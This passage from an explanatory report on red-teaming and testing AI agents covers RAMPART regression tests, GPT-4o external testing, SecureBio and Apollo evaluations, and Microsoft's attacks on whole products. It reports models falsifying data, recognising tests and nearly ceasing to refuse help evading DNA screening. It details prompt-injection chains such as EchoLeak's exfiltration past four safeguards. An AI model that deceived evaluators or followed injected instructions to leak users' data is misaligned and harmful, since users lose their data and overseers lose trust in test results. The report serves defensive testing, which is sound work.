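Snapshots are most useful when a team has to choose between models or check whether an updated model is worse at one known point. They take few resources to run and are repeatable, and a failure clearly comes from the model. Testers have to run the surrounding software to learn what it would have done.

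### One RAMPART test from threat to verdict

Microsoft released RAMPART as open-source software in May 2026. It builds on PyRIT, the attack software that Microsoft used on Phi-3. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, PyRIT mainly serves security researchers who attack a finished system, while RAMPART is for the engineers still building it. The engineers write each attack as a test in pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. The tests can run in continuous integration, which automatically tests every change to a program's code.

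If the email assistant's engineers have just given it access to a folder of shared reports, a test could go as follows.

1. Name the threat. Somebody could hide an order in a report and make the assistant send private data to an outside address.
2. Write the adapter. This is a short piece of code that passes messages to the assistant and returns its replies, along with any tool calls it made. The engineer also declares how much the adapter can observe: text only, tool calls, or tool calls and their effects.
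3. Plant the document. The test puts a poisoned report in the folder and, if necessary, waits until the search has indexed it.
4. Send a harmless request, such as "Summarize reports". The request contains no attack, because in this scenario the user is the victim.
5. Check the tool calls. The test looks for a call to the mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Engineers can combine several conditions, for example to catch the address in the written reply as well.
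6. Clean up. RAMPART removes the poisoned report, even if the test has crashed.
7. Record the verdict. If the assistant called the mail tool with that address, the run is UNSAFE. If not, it is normally SAFE.

The steps come from Microsoft's *XPIA*, a guide to cross-prompt injection attacks, Microsoft's name for prompt injections. The first version of RAMPART, 0.1.0, included only this type of attack. It was still the only version on the public Python package index in late November 2026, according to Microsoft's *RAMPART* page there.

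The verdict does not depend on what the assistant writes about its own conduct. If it sends the data and then writes a polite summary, the run still counts as UNSAFE. However, the test is narrow, so a check for calls to the mail tool would miss an assistant that put the same data into a calendar invitation.

A SAFE verdict can also be wrong because the search never found the poisoned report, so the model never received the attack. OWASP AI Exchange's advice to confirm that the search returns a planted message applies here too. RAMPART also lets testers avoid the problem by attaching the document directly to the request, though the test then skips the search.

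The adapter may also fail to report a tool call. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that an empty list means "no observations", not that nothing happened. If an engineer has declared that the adapter observes only text, RAMPART changes an unsupported SAFE to UNDETERMINED. But if the engineer has declared that it observes tool calls and then forgets to pass them on, the verdict stays SAFE, so the test could never fail. The simplest precaution is to run every new test on a deliberately vulnerable version of the assistant and check that the test fails.

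RAMPART also has tests called probes, which look for behaviour that the agent should show. Microsoft's *Overview* explains that the same check can be used in both attacks and probes. A call to the mail tool counts as a failure in an attack, but as a success in a probe where the user has asked to send an email. Engineers who run both will notice if they have stopped the theft by breaking the mail tool.

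Unlike a snapshot, a RAMPART test may run the model, the search and the tools together, so Microsoft compares it to an integration test. The test is still small because it covers a single threat and looks for only a few actions. Engineers who add a tool can include its test in the same set of code changes, so reviewers see both at once.

Tools need testing too, because an attacker can hide instructions in the description a model reads to learn what a tool is for. One b³ snapshot uses a weather tool with a poisoned description to steal a user's chat history. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team described an attack through a poisoned tool in which every step looked routine, so the usual alerts might not trigger. A test that checks for a specific action can detect that action even when it looks routine.

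### Clarity: questions before there is any code

Engineers can only write a RAMPART test for a threat that somebody has thought of. Microsoft released a second tool, Clarity, to help teams identify threats at the design stage. It runs as a desktop program, on a web page or inside an AI coding tool, and guides a team through a structured conversation about the problem, the possible solutions, how each could fail and the decisions the team has made.

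In Microsoft's example, a team wants to let several people edit a document at the same time. Clarity's questions include what should happen when two people change the same paragraph, and whether the team needs live editing or only needs to make sure that nobody loses work. Preventing lost work may call for a much simpler design, which would fail in different ways.

Engineers could similarly ask whether the email assistant needs to send emails at all. If it only wrote drafts, and the user sent them from the ordinary mail program, an injected instruction could no longer make the assistant forward a password without the user sending the email. Some attacks would remain, such as the image link that carries private text to an outside server, but the engineers would have removed the most dangerous tool before writing any tests for it.

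Several AI "thinkers" separately examine the plan for possible failures, from the angles of security, human error, hostile users and daily operation. The team then groups related failures, traces their causes and decides how to deal with them. Clarity saves the results as plain text files next to the code, so colleagues can review changes to them as they would review changes to code. It also tracks which files depend on which. If the team changes its description of the problem, Clarity warns that the list of failures may be out of date.

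In *Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*, CyberScoop quotes Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, describing the central question as "should you be doing this in the first place?" Majumdar and colleagues wanted red teams to ask the same question when a product is first conceived. Testers can write attacks based on the failures Clarity lists, though Clarity doesn't attack anything itself.

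Microsoft argues for questioning a design early because the most expensive safety failures it sees usually go back to design decisions that nobody questioned. By the time a red team finds the problem, the company has built most of the product. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures to support it and doesn't compare designs made with and without Clarity. A team might also treat a folder of AI-written failure analyses as proof that it has thought hard about the product.

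### Turning one finding into a regression test

Red teams and real incidents are the other main source of threats. Suppose a red team finds that the email assistant follows an instruction in a calendar invitation's notes and forwards a password-reset message. A written report may lead to a fix, but unlike a regression test, it can't show whether the fault comes back six months later with a new model.

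The engineers first reproduce the attack. They plant the same invitation, ask the assistant what is on tomorrow's calendar, and confirm that the test fails. If it passes, they have not captured the finding yet. Then they widen the failure condition from the one address the red team used to any outside address, because the assistant should not forward a password to any of them.

Next they write variants of the attack, with the instruction in another language, in a different field of the invitation or in the style of a message from the IT department. RAMPART can generate variants automatically. They repair the assistant only after the variants are ready, then run the original attack, the variants and some harmless requests. From then on, the tests run whenever somebody changes the product.

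Microsoft's own incident team has worked this way. Siva Kumar told Help Net Security, in *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, that the team used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of one reported vulnerability and measured how well each one worked. Engineers then applied repairs for all of them and tested again. He said the work took hours instead of the weeks experts would have needed, though CyberScoop puts the manual work at a week. Neither article reports how many variants worked before or after the repairs, so the story is evidence that RAMPART saves time, but much weaker evidence that the repairs were good.

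Other developers offer similar tools. *From Red-Team Finding to Regression Test*, a tutorial from the testing-software company Giskard, shows how to run an automatic scan on a deliberately weak support chatbot, fix the chatbot, rerun the same tests, and then turn one finding into a permanent check.

Microsoft writes that a problem covered by such a test "never silently regresses". That would be nearly true for ordinary software, but with an agent it depends on how often the fault appears. If a change brings the weakness back and the attack works one time in ten, a test with five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time.

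### How many runs are enough?

Because agents behave unpredictably, RAMPART can repeat each test. Microsoft's announcement gives the example rule that an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs", which means at least eight out of 10.

If an agent is unsafe in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly k safe runs out of n is

P(k) = C(n, k) × (1 − p)ᵏ × pⁿ⁻ᵏ

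where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Take an agent that is unsafe 30 percent of the time, well outside the limit. It has a 23.3 percent chance of eight safe runs, 12.1 percent of nine and 2.8 percent of ten. So it passes about 38 percent of the time.

People often rerun a failed test when they suspect bad luck. If the engineers give this agent up to three tries, its chance of passing at least once rises to 76 percent.

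An agent that is unsafe 10 percent of the time, well within the limit, passes a test about 93 percent of the time. If a team has 50 independent tests and the agent is unsafe 10 percent of the time in each, all 50 pass only about 3 percent of the time (0.93^50). The team would see a failure almost every time it changed the code, and would soon learn to ignore failures.

More runs help with both problems. With 100 runs per test, the 30 percent agent passes less than 2 percent of the time, and the 10 percent agent passes all 50 tests about 96 percent of the time. But this takes 5,000 runs for every code change instead of 500. A team might reasonably do ten runs per test after each change and 100 every night or before a release.

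RAMPART's rule is stricter than the one in the announcement. To pass, a test must have no UNSAFE runs, and its share of SAFE runs must reach the threshold, according to the source code in Microsoft's *API Reference* and the description in its *CI Integration*. With the 80 percent threshold, the other 20 percent can therefore include only runs that crashed or had no clear result. Eight safe runs and two errors would pass, but nine safe runs and one unsafe run would fail.

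The choice between the two rules makes a large difference. The table gives the chance that an agent passes one test.

| Rule | Unsafe 1% of the time | Unsafe 10% of the time | Unsafe 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, at least 80% safe | 97% | 73% | 34% |
| 10 runs, at least 80% safe | over 99.9% | 93% | 38% |
| 10 runs, none unsafe | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 100 runs, at least 80% safe | over 99.9% | 99.9% | under 2% |
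| 100 runs, none unsafe | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

The first row matters because Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the guide for new users, has a test with three runs and a threshold of 80 percent. All three runs have to be safe, since two out of three is only 67 percent. An agent that is unsafe 30 percent of the time still passes about one time in three.

For a serious action such as sending out passwords, the stricter rule is better, since an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. A rule that accepts up to 20 percent unsafe runs suits small faults, such as a reminder with the wrong tone. Under the stricter rule, however, a large set of tests will rarely pass in full. If an agent has only a 1 percent chance of acting unsafely in each run, a set of 50 tests with ten runs each will pass in full less than 1 percent of the time. A team then needs a way to decide which failures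 should block a release.

Models can also rank differently by average success rate than under the rule that every run must succeed. Microsoft had models attempt each task in a set 20 times. GPT-5.4 had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, 65.36 percent versus 58.31 percent, but Astra completed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and GPT-5.4 only 128. These were tests of ability, but safety tests could show the same pattern. An agent that always fails on a few attacks may have the same average as one that occasionally fails on all of them, but the two need different fixes.

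Passing every run is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. Fifty runs without a failure can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a true failure rate of almost 6 percent, because an agent that is unsafe 5.8 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing all 50. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a team needs 299 runs without a failure.

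Reporting the range along with the result would be more honest. agent-eval-kit's *Statistics & Trials*, the documentation of another testing tool, describes a 95 percent confidence interval for each test's pass rate. It uses the Wilson score method, by which eight safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 49 to 94 percent. With 80 safe runs out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent.

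All these calculations are for repeated runs of one attack. A hundred runs with the same poisoned report give a good estimate for that report but very little information about others. Strong and weak attacks differed so much in the b³ data that a team limited to 100 runs will usually learn more by running ten different attacks ten times each.

### Who writes the tests, and what they repair

With RAMPART, the engineers who build an agent also write and run its tests, and they treat a failure like any other bug. Microsoft deliberately departed from its approach to Phi-3, where the red team was separate from the people who trained the model. The engineers know which tools the agent has and what each is supposed to do, and they can write a test on the day they add a tool instead of waiting months for a specialist team.

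But engineers who overlooked a danger when they designed a feature will probably overlook it again when they test it. They also choose the number of runs, the threshold and which action counts as a failure. When a deadline is close, narrowing the definition of failure a little is easier than redesigning the mail tool. Microsoft says RAMPART should work alongside dedicated red teams, whose findings become new tests. Companies could also require someone outside the team to approve any change that makes a safety test easier to pass.

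Engineers may also fix the test case without fixing the underlying weakness. In the calendar invitation example, they could block the attacker's address, filter out the phrase the red team used, or add an instruction to ignore orders in invitations. Any of these might make the test pass, but an attacker could then use a new address, rephrase the order or put it in an attached file. If the mail tool itself required the user's approval before sending anything to a new outside address, the wording of the order would matter much less.

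Generating 100 variants makes a superficial repair harder, but the engineers can still fit their repair to the variants, particularly if one program wrote them all in a similar style. Phi-3's test prompts had the same problem. A red team can guard against this by withholding some variants until the engineers have finished, then running them and spending a few hours attacking the repair with new ideas.

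## GPT-4o: four rounds of outside testing while the product was built

The tests of Phi-3 and the email assistant started from dangers already listed, but a product with a new kind of ability can fail in ways nobody has anticipated. OpenAI faced this problem in early 2024 with GPT-4o, a single neural network that takes in text, sound, images and video and can answer in speech. It responds to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person in conversation.

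OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4o to more than 100 outside testers, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety report it published in August 2024. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Their fields ranged from chemistry and cybersecurity to law and child safety. Their job was to explore what the model could do, including anything risky that nobody had expected, and to attack the safeguards as OpenAI added them.

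### The four phases

Testing ran from early March to late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | State of the model and safeguards | Input and output | Conversations | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Text and audio in; text and audio out | One message, one answer | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Text, audio and images in; text and audio out | One or several turns | Internal tool |
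| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Text, audio and images in; text, audio and images out | Several turns | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final release candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Several turns, in real time | iPhone app |

The numbers add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

In the first three phases, testers used a tool that customers would never see. Phase 4 was close to an end-to-end test because testers talked to the app's Advanced Voice Mode as a user would. This matters more for speech than for text, since a phone picks up background noise and echoes, and people interrupt the model. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that all three weakened the model's safety behaviour.

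OpenAI had already released GPT-4o in May 2024 with text as its only output, holding back the new speech function. When the system card came out on 8 August, Advanced Voice Mode was in alpha testing with a small group of users, and outside testers were still attacking the API, through which other companies' software can use the model. For the alpha, OpenAI told the model not to sing at all, to stop it reproducing copyrighted songs.

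Two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, began their tests only after the text version was released, so the public would already have been using it if either had found something alarming. METR measured how well GPT-4o could carry out long tasks on its own and found no significant increase over GPT-4. Apollo tested for the abilities a model would need to scheme against its overseers and thought catastrophic scheming unlikely.

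Because OpenAI released text first, it could reuse its text safety tests as a partial check on speech. A speech program read the test prompts aloud, and a classifier scored a transcript of GPT-4o's spoken answer. The answers were safe in 93 percent of the spoken tests and 95 percent of the written ones, so the safety training for text had mostly carried over. However, the prompts used clean synthetic voices, and OpenAI acknowledges that real conversations include other intonations, noise and people talking over one another.

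### How OpenAI handled one finding

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI calls these instances rare but does not give a rate or say in which testing phase they occurred. A model that can copy a voice from a short clip could help fraudsters impersonate people. Most people would also find it disturbing to hear an app answer in their own voice.

OpenAI's reused text tests could not have detected this, because a transcript is the same whichever voice speaks the words. This is a good reason to have people explore a new product before anyone writes automated tests for it.

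The next task was to decide what the model should have done. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a key difficulty after any round of testing. Some findings are violations of an existing policy, but others require the company to write a new policy or change its idea of how the model should behave. Here the rule was simply that the assistant should always speak in the preset voice that the product has selected.

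OpenAI then added two safeguards. It trained the model on sample answers in the preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model speaks and cuts the answer off if the voice doesn't match the preset one.

OpenAI tested the classifier on clips of other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. It measured recall (the share of real deviations the classifier caught) and precision (the share of the classifier's alarms that were correct).

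| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. The perfect recall is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many clips it tested, so the true miss rate is uncertain. The recall figure also covers only "meaningful" deviations, and OpenAI does not list any clips that a person made to fool the classifier.

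The precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common real deviations were in the test. If half the clips were deviations, a precision of 0.96 means that the classifier would cut off about 4 percent of normal conversations. If only one clip in 100 was a deviation, it would cut off about 0.04 percent. Users would probably not tolerate the first rate for long, but most would never notice the second. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may disconnect more conversations than necessary when people don't speak English.

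The system card still lists unintentional voice imitation as a weakness of the model. OpenAI made the product safer by running a classifier on the model's output, so any other product that used the model for speech would need a similar safeguard.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access that a company can give outside testers.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
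|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | The model's early abilities, and what the first safety training should cover | Its full abilities, and how safe the released product will be |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests, and which filters the product may need | How safe the released product will be |
| Before release, safeguards in both model and product | Whether the filters and other protections around the model work | The effect of monitoring and of action against abusive users, which may not be in place yet |
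| After release | How the whole product behaves, including its tools, monitoring and enforcement | The chance to fix a fault before users meet it |

Phase 1 of GPT-4o's testing roughly matches the first row of the table, phases 2 and 3 the second, and phase 4 the third. METR and Apollo had the fourth kind of access to the text version.

The tests in the first row can mislead, because an early checkpoint lacks the finished model's safeguards and has also had less of the training that makes a model useful. Ahmad and colleagues note that such models are harder to use and generally don't show everything the finished model will be able to do. If a chemist fails to get dangerous instructions from one, it may be because the model can't yet follow a complicated request. To find out the worst a finished model could do, testers need the finished model with its safeguards removed. Companies don't always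 have such a version ready, and preparing one takes extra work.

### Whether early results still hold at release

For a few tests, OpenAI published GPT-4o's scores for both an early version and the version it released.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
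| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

In the last test, the model should refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence but may say that the speaker seems to have a British accent.

The early version wrongly complied with 17 percent of requests to identify a voice, and the released version with 2 percent. A report based on the early version would have overstated the released version's rate more than eightfold. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early results may become obsolete in this way by the time the company has updated the system.

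An outdated all-clear is more dangerous than an outdated warning, which wastes some effort. Later training may give the model new abilities or weaken its refusals, and a company that relies on the earlier test won't know. The risk depends on what changed and how close the earlier result was to a limit. If a company sets the danger level at 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge and a checkpoint scores 15, a little more training is unlikely to raise the score to 60. If the checkpoint scores 57, the company should test the final version.

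OpenAI had to make this judgement for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024. It had run some tests on a near-final checkpoint. According to the *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card, the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and the base model stayed the same. OpenAI decided that its results for the most serious risks still applied, and ran its ordinary safety tests on the released version.

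In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the published data did not describe the model people were getting. He also thought the scores on dangerous abilities were too low to be believable, even for a weaker checkpoint. OpenAI's reasoning is plausible, since most of a model's knowledge is already in the base model. But better instruction-following could help a model complete long tasks, and only another test can show whether it did.

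One compromise is to run the slow tests early and repeat the quick ones at the end. One company, apparently OpenAI, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had evaluated an earlier checkpoint and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. This would detect a change in anything the automated tests measure, but it doesn't repeat the open-ended exploration that revealed the voice imitation.

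A company can reuse human testers' findings on later versions by turning them into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL-E 3. Testers had found ways to get sexual images, self-harm images and pictures that could spread misinformation. OpenAI took some of their prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the prompts that broke the rules. This works like a RAMPART regression test, except that the original finding came from outside the company.

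### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one called the change "reckless".

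The Decoder describes two further complaints from the same report. One was that OpenAI had run its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, it gives a model extra training to see how dangerous it could become. The other complaint was about testing one version of a model and releasing another, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

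The point about automation is fair, since a company with faster tests can run as many in fewer days. It is weaker for new kinds of ability, because people first have to discover what to test. The reply about checkpoints is less satisfying, because OpenAI can't be sure the final version behaves like the checkpoint without testing it too.

### What outside testers received in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had access to a near-final version for three days and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. Apollo therefore tested this model before release, unlike the text version of GPT-4o, but had very little time.

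In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. However, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and the testing period was so short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

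The UK's AI Security Institute also had limited time. It measured Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, but could not finish testing whether people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent. The security company Gray Swan, a third tester, had a checkpoint with safeguards switched on and a ready-made collection of 1,810 prompt injections. A fixed set of attacks like this suits a short testing period much better than an open-ended investigation does. When the attacker had 15 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

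The most detailed timetable is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated release candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

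The versions it received were better suited to the job than GPT-4o's early checkpoints. They shared one underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards:

- one with the product's biological filters switched off, so that only the model's own refusals remained
- one that OpenAI calls "railfree", with no biological safeguards in either the model or the product
- versions with all the safeguards that customers would get

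This separates how finished the model is from how well protected it is, which OpenAI's table of access combines. SecureBio could use the railfree version to measure what the model could do, and the other versions to see which safeguard stopped the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio had also received a railfree version of the earlier model.

In one test, an agent's task is to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. With the filters off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first GPT-6.2 version refused only 2.1 percent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to avoid the checks, which could also work for a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100 percent.

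The versions with full safeguards had refused every request from the start. If SecureBio had tested only the customer product, it would not have learned that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. This weakness matters because an attacker may get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted researchers. As with Phi-3, though, the improved score comes from the same test that exposed the problem.

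These 18 days can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's nearly four months, which covered four rounds and a far wider range of subjects. Companies also release models much faster now. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a programme as long as GPT-4o's would not have fitted between the two releases. Outside testers can save time by reusing the tests they wrote for the previous model, which is how SecureBio could tell within four days that the refusals had disappeared, but they would have no earlier tests to reuse for a new ability like GPT-4o's speech.

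## Microsoft's attacks on whole products: faults that tests of parts miss

SecureBio found a model that had almost stopped refusing dangerous requests, but the filters in front of it still worked. Conversely, an assembled product can fail even when every part passes its own tests.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find a fault in an application and email a report to a teammate. The agent has to read the application's settings, which include passwords, and send an email. The programmer wants both actions, so each tool would pass a test on its own. But an instruction hidden in a log file makes the agent copy the passwords into the report. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* and point out that such leaks can happen even when every tool call matches what the user asked for. They compared eleven defences for agents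 and judged that none covered every route to harm. For instance, most of the defences for general-purpose agents rely on the tools being trustworthy.

Two parts that each work correctly can also leak information when combined. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which an eavesdropper reconstructed encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one after another. The attack did not rely on any fault in the model, and the only remedy was to transmit the answers more securely. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, compares such combinations to household cleaners that are safe on their own but dangerous when mixed.

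### How Microsoft's red team describes an attack

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues published the lessons in January 2025. According to SC Media, apps and features made up 45 percent of the products, models 24 percent, plugins 16 percent and copilots 15 percent, so about three quarters were more than a bare model.

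The team describes every attack under five headings. The table applies these headings to two of the team's examples, a hypothetical attack on an email assistant and a real operation against a video service.

| Heading | Email assistant | Video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | An AI application that processes uploaded videos |
| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user |
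| Technique | An email with a hidden prompt injection | A video file built to exploit a known software flaw |
| Weakness | Models often fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from other text | An outdated video library |
| Impact | The assistant shows a malicious link, which could lead to stolen data or malware | Access to internal resources and greater privileges |

The team recommends starting with impact, even though it comes last. Testers first ask what harm the product could do where people will use it, then work backwards to the routes an attacker could take. One company might use a model to help customers write stories, while another might use the same model to summarise patient records, where it could do far more damage.

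The actor the team plays can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user receives it than when someone has worked to extract it.

Keeping the technique separate from the weakness helps engineers repair the underlying fault instead of just blocking one attack. A weakness may need several repairs, and one attack may exploit several weaknesses. The teams that build the products, not the red team, are responsible for fixing the problems it finds.

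### An outdated video library

The video service used an old version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, that was vulnerable to server-side request forgery. An attacker could upload a specially made video to make the server send requests for them, and so reach internal resources that were closed to the public.

The attack would have worked just as well if the model had had perfect safety training, because the flaw was in FFmpeg. The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, so that an attacker would gain much less from a similar flaw in future.

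This is a good argument against testing only the model, but a weaker one for end-to-end tests, because a routine check for outdated software could probably have found the same fault in minutes. But a team focused on the AI may leave the video library off its list of parts to test. An end-to-end attack makes up for an incomplete list, because the attacker can try any input the product accepts.

### Small weaknesses joined together

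Another operation did depend on how the parts worked together. The red team first used prompt injections to identify a product's internal functions. It then used another to make the product write a script that called them. Finally, it ran the script, which sent out private user data.

Someone who tested these steps separately might have rated them all as minor. Internal function names are not secret the way passwords are, and many products write and run code because customers want them to. The steps became serious only because each supplied what the next needed.

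*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 91 to 96 percent for chained attacks, well above its overall averages, even though a longer chain has more places to fail.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that tests aimed only at models may find attacks that don't work on the finished product, and that tests will miss working attacks if they ignore filters, databases and other ordinary software.

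### EchoLeak

The best-documented public example is EchoLeak, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal private data from Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

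The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search could fetch the email along with genuine documents. The email's instructions made Copilot put private information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. The attack combined a prompt injection with the image-link attack from the email assistant's interface test.

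Four safeguards stood in the way.

| Safeguard | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Stop emails that contain orders for the AI | The email addressed its instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside websites from answers | It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not a less common one |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading images from anywhere else | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites |
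| Source references | Show which emails an answer drew on | The email asked not to be mentioned, and Copilot complied |

Two of these failures, in the link filter and the list of approved sites, were faults in fairly ordinary web software. Testers who examined the link filter alone might have found the gap but given it a low priority, because the browser would normally refuse to contact an unknown site. Testers who examined the Microsoft service alone would have seen it fetch web content, as intended.

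Aim Labs found the full attack by improving weaker ones. The first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. A later version loaded an image automatically, but worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The researchers kept searching the approved services until they found one that required no invitation. A tester with a fixed list of attacks would probably have stopped much earlier.

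According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft received the report in January, deployed a fix in May, and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed that the fault had affected no customers. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had a commercial reason to stress how new and dangerous EchoLeak was, but Microsoft also treated the fault as a real vulnerability.

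Attacking whole products doesn't guarantee that a company will find such a chain first. Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations on its Copilot tools and other AI models in 2024, according to DIGIT, but outsiders found EchoLeak the following January.

### What three good safeguards add up to

Companies often justify several layers of safeguards with a multiplication. If three safeguards each stop 90 percent of attacks, each one lets through 10 percent. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

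0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

But if the same attacks defeat all three, the share is 10 percent, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

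Now suppose a company tests each of its three safeguards with 1,000 attacks.

| How the failures overlap | First misses | Second misses | Third misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Same attacks every time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No attack defeats all three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The separate tests give identical results in every row. More attacks would make each 10 percent estimate more precise, but testers can't work out the last column without recording which attacks each safeguard missed and checking how much the lists overlap.

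For two safeguards on the same set of attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each safeguard misses, P is the share that both miss, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard misses 10 percent, P = 0.01 + 0.09ρ. P is then 1 percent with no correlation, 5.5 percent with a correlation of 0.5, and 10 percent with perfect correlation.

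Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for safeguards that check an agent's actions before they take effect. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for dangerous patterns in an action's text. The others were AI models that judged whether the action was safe. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed separately | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
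|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding a second AI judge cut the first one's misses to about half. Adding the rules instead cut them to about an eighth, even though the rules were less accurate on their own. A company that ranked safeguards by their separate scores would have added the second judge, which prevented fewer misses.

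Yang also tried adding a set of rules for cloud services. This cut the rules' misses by about a fifth, but it caught no additional actions that a group of three AI judges had missed. A test of the rules alone would have shown clear progress, even though the combined protection from the rules and judges stayed the same.

These percentages count an action as caught if a safeguard referred it to a human. If nobody reviews the referrals, or people approve them without looking, the percentages are too high. Yang found that counting referrals as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions. The test also used a fixed set of actions. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, so the good result for rules plus a judge may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

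### Which joint test to run

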